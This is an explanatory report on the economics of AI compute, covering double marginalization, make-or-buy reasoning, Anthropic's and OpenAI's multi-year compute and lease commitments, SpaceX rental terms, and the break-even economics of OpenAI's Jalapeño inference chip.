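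Evidence of hold-up would be a supplier raising its price after a laboratory had tied itself to the supplier's equipment, or a laboratory refusing to make a useful investment for fear of this. The public record mostly shows that laboratories are exposed to the risk. For example, the 90-day exit clause in SpaceX's contract with Anthropic exposes Anthropic to hold-up, but it doesn't show that SpaceX has taken advantage of its position.

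### The double margin

A supplier with market power charges more than its costs, and a buyer with market power adds a second markup. A merger can remove one of these markups. Economists usually trace this argument to Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950).

Suppose customers will buy *Q* units of an AI product at a price of *P* = 100 − *Q*. Each unit needs one unit of an input, which costs the supplier 20 to make. The AI firm has no costs besides the input.

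- **The AI firm's choice:** If it pays *w* for each unit of input, it earns (100 − *Q* − *w*) × *Q*. This is greatest when *Q* = (100 − *w*)/2.
- **The supplier's choice:** The supplier foresees this and earns (*w* − 20) × (100 − *w*)/2, which is greatest when *w* = 60.
- **The result with two firms:** The AI firm sells 20 units at a price of 80. The supplier makes 40 on each, or 800, and the AI firm makes 20 on each, or 400. Their joint profit is 1,200.
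- **The result with one firm:** An integrated firm treats the input as costing 20. It earns (100 − *Q* − 20) × *Q*, which is greatest at 40 units. The price is 60 and the profit is 1,600.

Customers also gain, because they buy twice as many units at a lower price. But a merger is only one way to achieve this, as other versions of the example show.

| Arrangement | Input price | Final price | Units | Supplier's profit | AI firm's profit | Joint profit |
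|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate monopolists | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| One integrated firm | 20 (internal) | 60 | 40 | – | – | 1,600 |
| Several competing suppliers | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Input at cost, plus a fixed fee of 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| AI firm could make the input itself for 40 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |

If several suppliers compete, they push the input price down to 20 and there is no first markup to remove. A supplier can also remove the markup by contract if it sells at cost and collects a fixed fee, which doesn't affect how many units the AI firm wants to sell. Any fee between 800 and 1,200 leaves both firms better off than when they set their prices separately. Spulber (2016) reaches a similar result in a more general model, in which suppliers and producers bargain over whole supply schedules and end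 up with the highest joint profit.

The last row helps explain Friar's phrase "credible choice". The AI firm never makes the input, but because it could do so for 40, the supplier cannot charge more than that, and the AI firm's profit rises from 400 to 900. In the example, the ability to make the input is worth maintaining as long as doing so costs less than 500. A company that designs its own chip may therefore gain from it even while most of its work runs on Nvidia chips.

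*Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization* (Kwoka and Slade, 2020) lists several other assumptions that often fail. A supplier's markup does less harm if the buyer can use less of the expensive input, as an AI firm does when it sends easy questions to a smaller model. Some prices may rise after a merger if the merged firm also sells rivals' products, which matters for clouds that offer several laboratories' models. The merger itself also doesn't reduce the resources each unit takes, such as electricity and silicon, so the benefit comes entirely from selling more units.

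Divisions of one company don't always act as a single firm. Kwoka and Slade cite research on American pay television which found that a division valued each dollar its sister divisions earned at only 79 cents. Suppose the AI division in the example still paid an internal price of 60, but counted 79% of the supplier's margin of 40 as a gain. It would treat the input as costing 28.40 and charge 64.20. Most of the benefit of integration would remain, though the example assumes the managers know what their sister division earns.

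AI supply contracts already contain terms that go beyond a simple price. AMD's warrant for OpenAI works rather like a volume rebate paid in shares. OpenAI also pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, which would normally act as a markup on every sale that uses costly compute. But the 2026 agreement caps the total, so if OpenAI expects to reach the cap anyway, the payment is close to a fixed fee and gives it little reason to raise prices.

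The argument for integration probably applies best where a small software company pays a laboratory's posted API price and adds its own margin. It would be confirmed if, after integration, products had lower prices and higher sales than before, relative to those of similar companies that still buy the model. Higher profit alone would not be enough, because an integrated firm can also profit by treating rivals badly.

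### Designing the chip, model and software together

Designing models and chips together can save resources, whereas removing a supplier's markup cannot. A model's size and structure determine how much memory it needs and how often its chips must exchange data. Engineers who control only the model have to fit it to the chips on sale. If they can also influence the chip's design, they can add memory or faster connections where the model needs them, or change the model where that is cheaper. They can also adjust the software that distributes requests among the machines.

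OpenAI reports that its first inference chip, Jalapeño, did well in a public benchmark. Its *Building abundant intelligence* (Friar, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped engineers cut the cost of serving models by 20%. Better handling of context and earlier reasoning also raised the same model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of public puzzles, from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output and no change to the model itself.

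These are large gains, and the software ones did not require OpenAI to own a data centre or a chip. Joint design depends on people sharing information and agreeing on changes, which partners can also do under contract. To make a convincing case for ownership, a firm would have to compare the jointly designed system with the best one on sale at the same date, include the cost of the design team, and explain why a partner with the same information could not have matched it.

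The main objection is that the firm may tie itself to an outdated design. Friar's July essay points out that firms must plan infrastructure years before they need it, while models and demand change much faster. A laboratory that had designed a chip with 50% more computing per watt than Nvidia's H100 would have lost its lead as soon as Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived. A firm that rents chips can switch when its contract ends, but a firm that has designed its own has already spent the money, and its chip team has an incentive to argue for another generation.

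Williamson notes that a firm can choose how specific to make an asset. It can give up some performance to keep its options open. Anthropic does this by running Claude on chips from several makers, which requires it to support software for each. OpenAI plans to use Jalapeño alongside chips from Nvidia, AMD and others, which limits the damage if a later version disappoints.

### Security of supply

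A firm may also integrate because it fears it can't buy enough infrastructure at a reasonable price. Altman told Stratechery that securing the infrastructure to meet demand was "brutally difficult". Electricity, buildings, chip production and paying customers must all be in place at about the same time, and a delay in one leaves the others idle.

A shortage of the input weakens the double-margin argument. If only 20 units are available, the integrated firm in the earlier example can sell no more than 20 and will charge 80 each. The merger affects who gets the scarce units and who keeps the profit, but customers pay the same price as before. A laboratory may therefore have a good reason to want control, but the public gains little.

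Owning one layer often moves the shortage to the next. Stratechery's interviewer pointed out that Nvidia and AMD both depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC, so buying from both gives less protection than it seems. Altman replied that he would like TSMC to build more capacity, but did not suggest that OpenAI should make chips itself. Even Google, which has its own data centres and chip designs, has turned to SpaceX for GPUs.

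The strongest evidence that owning a layer secures supply would be a shortage in which firms that owned the layer received their capacity on time while similar firms with contracts did not. A firm would still have to weigh that benefit against the cost of idle machines if demand fell short. A long lease may give much the same protection as ownership, but it brings many of the same fixed costs.

### The loop from products to research

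Friar's broadest argument is that integration reinforces itself. Better models make better products, which bring in more users and revenue. The revenue pays for research and compute, and the company learns from usage what to improve. In her August essay she calls this OpenAI's "compounding advantage". Friar's *The Work Now Within Reach* (September 2026) repeats the argument with more figures. She supports some of these steps with numbers but only asserts others.

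| Link | What OpenAI has published | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Better models lower the cost of serving users | A 20% cut in serving costs, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol | How much of the saving came from the model and how much from the engineers |
| OpenAI's own chip lowers the cost further | Benchmark results on three public models | The cost in daily service; in September, deployment was still months away |
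| Lower costs lead to lower prices | Price cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra | Whether costs fell as far as prices |
| Lower prices lead to more use | No direct measurement | How much of the growth would have happened anyway |
| More use improves the models | A description of how feedback guides research | The size of the improvement |
| Revenue pays for research and compute | No figures in these essays | How much of the money comes from investors and partners |
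| AI agents speed up research | 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | How much more the researchers discover |

The technical links are better supported than the commercial ones. For example, a 20% fall in serving costs could account for Terra's 20% price cut, but for only a small part of Luna's 80% cut. OpenAI may have found other savings for Luna, accepted a lower margin or responded to a competitor. Customers benefit in each case, but only savings would show that the loop is working as Friar describes.

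In her best figure on usage, people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and used it for about twice as many kinds of task. This shows habits growing over time, but it doesn't measure the effect of prices either. Measuring that would require comparing people who got a lower price with similar people who did not.

"Compounding" is also a stronger claim than "each part helps the others". Suppose a 10% improvement brings in enough revenue and information to produce another 5%, which then produces 2.5%, and so on. The total never exceeds 20%. For the advantage to keep growing, each round has to return at least as much as the one before. OpenAI has not published an estimate of that return. Its advantage also depends on how fast its competitors improve. If Google and Anthropic run similar loops, all three can improve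 quickly without any of them pulling ahead.

Spending on infrastructure may also come before the revenue meant to pay for it. Altman told Stratechery that he expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for its infrastructure deals, but that OpenAI would help its suppliers find financing "ahead of revenue". The July essay also includes private capital and partnerships among the sources of funding for growth. Investors and lenders are therefore funding part of the loop now, in the hope that customer revenue will cover it later.

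Specialised companies are the clearest evidence against the idea that a firm must own everything. Nvidia supplies most of the industry without running a leading chatbot. Anthropic is integrated only from the model upwards, so its example supports integration at the top of the chain much more than at the bottom. Friar accepted part of this point in July, when she wrote that the loop "does not require owning every asset" and that what matters is coordinating the system and learning across it.

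Evidence from other industries suggests that learning may be the more important of the two. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, studied American goods producers that owned successive stages of production. About half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to their own company's downstream plants. The economists suggest that common ownership mainly helps companies share intangible inputs, such as management skill. An AI firm might likewise gain more from engineers who understand both chips and models than from using every chip it owns. If so, counting the firm's data centres would not measure the benefit of what its teams learn from one another.

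### Questions for a make-or-buy decision

A firm considering a chip, a data centre or a new product can ask these questions about its proposal, and outsiders can use them to judge the firm's explanation.

1. What would the firm be able to decide as an owner that it could not secure in a contract?
2. Could another customer use the asset tomorrow at nearly the same value? If so, buying or renting is probably safer.
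3. How many suppliers would bid today, and how many could still bid after the firm had adapted its software and staff to one of them?
4. If the supplier's margin is the problem, has the firm tried a fixed fee, a volume rebate or a credible threat to make the input itself?
5. If supply is the problem, which shortage would the firm face next?
6. What would it cost to switch if a much better alternative appeared in eighteen months?
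7. Who will run the new business, what will they stop doing, and will outside customers or suppliers keep them under pressure?
8. What result, by what date, would persuade the firm that it had made the wrong choice?

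## Securing compute by renting, leasing or building

Once a laboratory knows roughly how much compute it wants, it has to choose how to secure it. The options, from least to most control, are renting from a cloud for a short time, committing to a cloud for years, leasing chips, leasing a data centre that partners run, and building its own.

| Form | Who pays up front | Who bears the risk of idle or outdated chips | How fast capacity arrives | How it ends |
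|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term rental | The cloud company | Mostly the cloud company | Quickly, if machines are free | At short notice |
| Multi-year commitment | The cloud company | The laboratory, up to its minimum payment | Often after a year or more | At the end of the term, or if the supplier seriously breaches it |
| Chip lease | The chip maker or investors | The laboratory during the lease, the owner afterwards | When both the chips and a powered building are ready | After about five years |
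| Leased data centre | Developers and their lenders | The laboratory, for up to 20 years | Up to about two years after signing | At the end of a long term |
| Own data centre | The laboratory | The laboratory | In months if power and a building are available, otherwise in years | By sale, rental to others or a write-off |

Anthropic has used the first four, and had to disclose a good deal about them before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its first public prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it several times in November.

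### Renting at short notice

Short rentals suit a laboratory that can't predict its needs. The cloud company charges more for them because it has already bought the machines and takes the loss if nobody wants them later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic told investors that this compute cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts, and named it as a main cause of its operating loss.

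Most of it probably came from SpaceX. A customer that SpaceX calls Customer B provided 34.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Customer B is Anthropic. If so, SpaceX's revenue from Anthropic almost exactly matches Anthropic's short-term bill.

Anthropic needed this compute because it had ordered too little. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork, two of Anthropic's agents, surprised the company.

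How much compute a firm should order in advance depends on prices and on how likely the firm is to need it. Suppose committed compute costs $1 an hour whether or not the firm uses it, and short-term compute costs $1.50 an hour but the firm pays only for what it uses. An extra committed hour is worth ordering if the chance of needing it is above two thirds, since two thirds of $1.50 is $1.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026)). At that level, it would have about a 90% chance of needing everything it ordered. If cost were the only concern, this would be the right amount only if short-term compute cost about 11% more than compute ordered in advance, and Anthropic's premium seems larger.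 The better explanation for its caution is that a firm is more likely to survive a quarter of paying high short-term prices than a commitment it cannot pay.

### Committing years ahead

A multi-year commitment gives the laboratory a lower price and a claim on future machines. The cloud company pays for the buildings and chips, relying on the laboratory's promise to pay whether or not it uses them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's minimum commitments from the amendment of 2 November. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains how each contract can end.

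| Supplier | Amount | Period | Anthropic's way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As above, and for any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
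| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPU capacity | An estimated $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | Payments depend on delivery and other conditions |

The minimums in the first three rows total $276.2 billion, and Anthropic can't reduce that sum by using less. If a minimum were $10 billion and Anthropic used only $7 billion of services, it would generally still owe Google or Amazon the other $3 billion. The SpaceX figure is a maximum, so adding it to the minimums would give neither the amount Anthropic must pay nor the most it could pay.

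Compute from these contracts can be slow to arrive. Anthropic signed a contract with Microsoft in November 2025 for a term that began a year later. The company usually arranges capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub.

Two of the cloud providers also help Anthropic pay them. In spring 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions. Amazon bought about $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. This funding lets Anthropic order more compute than it could otherwise afford. But part of Google's additional funding depends on Anthropic's revenue, and Google can defer that part if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic could therefore lose access to that money when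 weak sales make its minimum payments hardest to meet.

### Leasing the chips

In a chip lease, an investor or manufacturer buys the accelerators, and the laboratory pays rent even if they sit idle or better ones come out. When the lease ends, the owner has to find a use for chips that may be several generations old.

Financing can further divide the risk that chips become outdated. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging, in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs, would support the chips' residual value (what they are worth after the lease), protecting the lenders who are first in line for repayment. The separate company's lenders and Broadcom would share the risk, while Anthropic would avoid paying for the chips up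 front.

Broadcom also leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to let it defer the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee each quarter. Instead of paying cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and each quarter's interest is added to the debt.

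At 9% interest, $1 billion of rent deferred for one year becomes a debt of $1.09 billion. After five years it would be about $1.56 billion, and the chips might be out of date. Deferring rent helps a company whose revenue is growing quickly, because it can use chips now and pay for them from later sales. If growth stops, it will be paying for old chips at the same time as new ones.

### Anthropic Direct

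Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases buildings from partners, including Fluidstack, and chooses the chips separately. Global Data Center Hub quotes the company's stated strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." The first of these sites opened in 2026.

Since Claude runs on several makers' chips, Anthropic can wait until the data center is ready to choose the chips that offer the best value. It has more say over the site than a cloud customer does, but it also bears more of the cost of a mistake. Data center developers can borrow to build because Anthropic has promised to pay for many years.

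According to Forlini, the leases that Anthropic began signing around 30 September 2026 for this programme require $125.2 billion in payments over five years, excluding interest. That is about $25 billion a year. Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom also run for five years, so most of the money probably pays for chips.

Some of the arrangements for buildings and power last 20 years, with payments that rise every year. They include compute payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity. Some planned sites will have their own gas generators, and Anthropic will pay whatever the fuel costs. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's contract to buy power.

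The main risk in the plan is that the chips are due for replacement after five years, while the site commitment lasts 20. If Anthropic no longer needed a site after five years, it could return the chips but would still owe 15 years of payments for the building and power. If demand keeps growing, though, it will have a powered building ready for four generations of chips, while its competitors may still be looking for sites.

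### Building a data centre, then renting it to a rival

A firm that builds its own data centre pays the full cost up front, but no landlord can make it leave. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus sites this way.

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus II, with about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs between them, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Anthropic's Claude competes with SpaceX's assistant, Grok. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total price in its title.

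SpaceX had spare machines because it was moving its training to the newer Colossus II. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes SpaceX's aim to "monetize unused compute capacity" and reports that Anthropic would use the machines mainly to run Claude for its subscribers. SpaceX was helping a rival serve its customers. But idle chips lose value, and refusing would have helped Grok only if Anthropic had been unable to find the compute elsewhere.

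The rent was also high compared with what the machines cost. If each GPU cost $40,000 with its share of the server, 325,000 of them would cost $13 billion. The rent would cover that in a little over ten months, before electricity and staff, which is very quick for machines that should last for years. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* calculates that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month, but this is too short because the calculation almost certainly leaves out the chips. It uses a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an earlier draft of SpaceX's prospectus. A megawatt runs about 700 H100s, so this comes to roughly $4,000 per GPU, while the chips themselves sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

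SpaceX has since made a deal with another rival, Google, for 110,000 GPUs at $920 million a month. That is about $8,400 per GPU per month, compared with about $3,800 in Anthropic's original contract. Google may be getting newer chips, but a shortage of GPUs would also raise the price.

### What 90 days' notice is worth

The contract would reach its headline value of nearly $45 billion only if both companies kept it going for three years. The May wording, which Willison reproduced, let either company leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, added that they could give notice only after the first three months. The companies were therefore committed to about six months, worth at most $7.5 billion, or a sixth of the headline value. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the contract as a 180-day lease and said his company had asked for the short term.

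Anthropic and SpaceX enlarged the deal several times between May and October. Anthropic may now spend up to $120.5 billion, paying about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March 2027, so the second could end around the end of May. Even if that agreement covered all the capacity, Anthropic's firm payments from December onwards would be six months at $3.1 billion, or $18.6 billion, which is about 15% of the maximum.

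Anthropic risks a shortage because SpaceX could take back the machines in three months, while Anthropic usually needs 12 to 18 months to arrange new ones. It could be short of compute for about a year, or pay the going price for short-term capacity, however high. It would also have to move Claude's users to other machines, if it could find any, or limit their usage.

The risk for SpaceX is that it would lose a third of its revenue if Anthropic left. In June it told the US securities regulator, the SEC, that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was scarce. That is plausible in a shortage, when the notice clause gives SpaceX more bargaining power. If compute became plentiful, the clause would help Anthropic, which could threaten to leave for a cheaper supplier.

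SpaceX also cited the short notice period when the SEC's staff asked whether it should file the full contracts, as a company must do for some contracts on which its business substantially depends. It argued that a right to leave on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with that kind of dependence. The argument looks weaker now that the customer provides a third of SpaceX's revenue and neither side can give notice before January.

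### Why the published totals differ

Within three weeks of Anthropic's first public prospectus, published totals for its commitments ranged from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the difference comes from what people counted.

| Total | Who gives it | Version of the prospectus | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | 26 October | Cloud purchases, including the SpaceX ceiling |
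| $542–567 billion | Forlini | 26 October | $417 billion of commitments, plus the estimate for TPU capacity from 2028 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | 26 October | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | 26 October | Compute commitments as a whole |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after 30 September |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | 10 November | An updated total of purchase and lease obligations |

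The lowest figure comes from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), which describes it as the least that Anthropic has committed. The figure includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which is exactly the sum of the first three companies' minimums in October and SpaceX's $120.5 billion ceiling. Because SpaceX's amount is a ceiling, "at least" is too strong. Kahn's higher figure of $750 billion matches the sum of the $475 billion, $125.2 billion of leases and the top estimate of $150 billion for future TPU capacity.

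Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which must be a mistake. Global Data Center Hub reports that on that date Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not begun.

The prospectus lists purchase commitments separately from leases, which go on Anthropic's balance sheet only when they begin. By 30 June 2026, purchase commitments had reached $265.6 billion and leases that had not yet begun had reached $321.4 billion. Agreements after that date added about $245 billion. These figures add up to about $832 billion, though Global Data Center Hub warns that some of the measures overlap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October prospectus as showing roughly $800 billion.

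The difference of more than $300 billion between Forlini's total and the $895.4 billion in the first amendment a week later came mostly from obligations already in the October prospectus, not from new contracts. The prospectus listed those obligations in separate places, and Anthropic had left its own total blank. Anthropic did change Google's minimum that week, but only from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

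The best current total for Anthropic's obligations is $900.9 billion. Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Whether revenue can cover the payments depends more on when they are due than on their total. The table of obligations omits the TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031. If the total omits it too, Anthropic's plans exceed $1 trillion.

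### OpenAI, Stargate and its other suppliers

OpenAI has also relied on other companies to pay for its data centres. In January 2025 it announced Stargate with the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. They planned to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. SoftBank was to be responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations.

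People now use the name Stargate for the investment plan, the sites and OpenAI's contract with Oracle, so it is easy to count the same compute more than once. The partners hoped to spend the $500 billion on building, while under the Oracle contract OpenAI has agreed to pay for using computers. The two sums should not be added, because OpenAI's payments help to recover the cost of construction.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon's share is about $138 billion, which is its $248 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic together less Anthropic's minimum. These are face values, and the tracker includes some maximum amounts, so OpenAI could owe much less.

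OpenAI was actually using far less compute at the end of 2025, 1.9 gigawatts from all its suppliers combined. Of these figures, only that one measures compute OpenAI could use at the time. The signed contracts cover what suppliers have agreed to provide later, and the original Stargate announcement described what the partners wanted to build.

Outsiders know much less about how OpenAI could leave its contracts than about how Anthropic could. AIStockWire puts Anthropic's signed contracts at $671.5 billion, of which it classes $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, because OpenAI has not had to file a prospectus, and it may be just as tightly bound as Anthropic. AIStockWire also counts larger commitments for OpenAI than for Anthropic, so Anthropic's own total of $900.9 billion does not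 show that it has promised more.

Oracle's position is riskier than Microsoft's or Amazon's. All of the $300 billion that AIStockWire attributes to Oracle comes from OpenAI. If OpenAI used less compute than it expected, Oracle could be left with data centres built for one customer, even if the contract entitled it to payment.

### When capacity comes late or demand changes

A laboratory needs buildings with enough power to run its chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power ready. A laboratory can sometimes avoid waiting for the grid by using on-site gas generators, as Anthropic plans to do, but it then risks higher fuel prices.

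A large cloud company's own suppliers can also deliver late. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, according to Sean. If Anthropic's share were late, Anthropic could cancel the blocks Microsoft had not delivered and save the money, but it would still lack that compute.

Google negotiated a more useful clause with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* explains that SpaceX had to deliver the GPUs by 30 September 2026, with a month's grace. After that, Google could end the agreement, or keep the chips that had arrived and pay proportionally less. The second option matters because customers usually want whatever chips they can get during a shortage.

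A supplier may want its computing capacity for itself. SpaceX told the SEC that it could use the capacity it supplies to Anthropic for its own models if their agreements ended. Anthropic warns in its prospectus of the same risk with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and adds that they may learn about its business from how much compute it buys. Because all three are also competitors, a laboratory has good reason to spread its work among them, but a general shortage could lead them all to put their own products first.

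Even if the compute arrives on time, the laboratory's needs may also have changed by then. Zinner notes that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it spent 55% of its revenue on them, because revenue had grown much faster than the cost of capacity ordered in advance. Anthropic then ran short of compute and had to rent more at high prices. If revenue had grown more slowly, the same orders would have left it with idle machines. A firm that uses only 70% of the capacity it pays for spends 43% more on each hour it uses than it would at full use.

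An owner with too much compute can rent some of it out, as SpaceX did, but a laboratory that leases its compute can do so only if the contract allows subletting. For a company with payments due until 2045, the right to sublet could be worth more than a small discount on the rent.

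## Deciding whether to design chips

Whether a laboratory buys or rents its compute, much of the money ends up as profit for the company that designed the chips. Live in the Future, a small technology site, compares a price of about $35,000 for Nvidia's B200 with Epoch AI's estimate that the chip costs $5,700 to $7,300 to make, which leaves Nvidia roughly $28,500 per chip. A firm that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has reason to try to keep some of that money. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told the podcaster Lorica (*Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, 2026) that the company's chip project began when Altman and Brockman wanted to lower the cost of inference.

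### From workload to working rack

A firm that designs a chip usually leaves its manufacture to others. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a well-documented example. OpenAI (2026) announced it with the chip company Broadcom on 24 June 2026. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give more detail. They work for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that OpenAI invited into its laboratories. The work has seven stages:

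1. Engineers study the workload. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while writing the answer depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory. The balance between the two changes as people move from short chats to long tasks for agents.
2. They choose an architecture, which divides the chip's area and power between arithmetic, memory and connections. OpenAI placed each group of processor cores next to its own slice of memory, so that data travels less. It also uses the same chips for reading and writing, because separate pools would leave some chips idle whenever the balance changed.
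3. A design partner turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can produce. Broadcom did this for Jalapeño and also supplies networking chips. Celestica helped to design the boards and racks.
4. The firm sends the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out. TSMC makes Jalapeño. A revised version is already in production there, and should do about 25% more work per watt than the first samples.
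5. The chip needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor in the same package. Jalapeño's probably comes from Samsung.
6. Programmers write the code that runs each model on the chip. Some of OpenAI's routines run to about 3,000 lines.
7. Data-centre operators install the racks and find out how often they fail. A Jalapeño system has 128 chips and draws about 160 kilowatts, including the ordinary processors that manage it.

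OpenAI advertises nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan and colleagues count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, and get about 16 months to the tape-out in November 2025. They expect most of the production at the end of 2027. For a firm deciding whether to start, the relevant figure is the three and a half years from the first hires to chips in large numbers.

The firm's own chips still need capacity at much the same factories as Nvidia's. Introl's *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point* reports that every major in-house AI chip uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where demand is about three times supply. Akimitsu points out that scarce upstream inputs are usually a small part of the final product's cost, so losing access to them is a bigger danger than a high price. OpenAI has gained control over the design of its chip, but TSMC, Broadcom and three memory makers can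 each still delay its delivery.

### How many chips pay for a design

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the firm makes a thousand or a million, so the firm must make enough of them to recover that cost:

number of chips needed = fixed design cost ÷ saving per chip

If the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $5,000, the firm breaks even at 100,000 chips. At Jalapeño's power draw, those chips would need about 125 megawatts.

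The saving is the difference between two much larger sums, so a small change in either can erase it. Suppose the firm's own chip costs $20,000 to make and install, and does work that would otherwise need $25,000 of bought chips. The table shows how the saving changes under different assumptions.

| Case | Design cost | Cost of the same work on bought chips | Saving per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
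| Original plan | $500 million | $25,000 | $5,000 | 100,000 |
| Better chips on the market do the same work for 10% less | $500 million | $22,500 | $2,500 | 200,000 |
| The firm's own chip does 10% less work because it is idle more often | $500 million | $22,500 | $2,500 | 200,000 |
| The chip is a year late, adding $100 million in costs, and bought chips improve by 10% | $600 million | $22,500 | $2,500 | 240,000 |
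| Bought chips improve by 10% and the firm's own chip does 10% less work | $500 million | $20,250 | $250 | 2 million |
| Bought chips improve by 20% | $500 million | $20,000 | None | Never breaks even |

Idle time is a particular risk for a chip built only for inference, because the firm can't use it for training when demand from users is low. Such a chip may also be hard to rent out, since other companies would have to adapt their software to it. The firm has to redo this calculation for every generation of chip, although it can reuse some of the software and experience. OpenAI is already working on its second and third chips.

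The formula leaves out the value of using less electricity when the firm can't get more of it. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI is short of powered data centres rather than money. A chip that does 1.5 times as much work per watt would let a 300-megawatt site do the work of a 450-megawatt one. That could justify designing a chip even if it doesn't reduce the price the firm pays for chips.

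### Jalapeño's results

OpenAI published its first measurements of the Jalapeño chip on 25 August 2026. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with two Nvidia Blackwell systems on InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. The benchmark measures how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a system processes each second. OpenAI tested one of its own open models, GPT-OSS, and two Chinese models.

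| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Shortest time to complete a request, Jalapeño and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.03 and 1.80 seconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.65 and 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.56 and 5.31 seconds |

Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt at its peak, and its fastest responses took 28% to 57% as long. Improving one of these usually worsens the other, so a lead in both is impressive for a first design.

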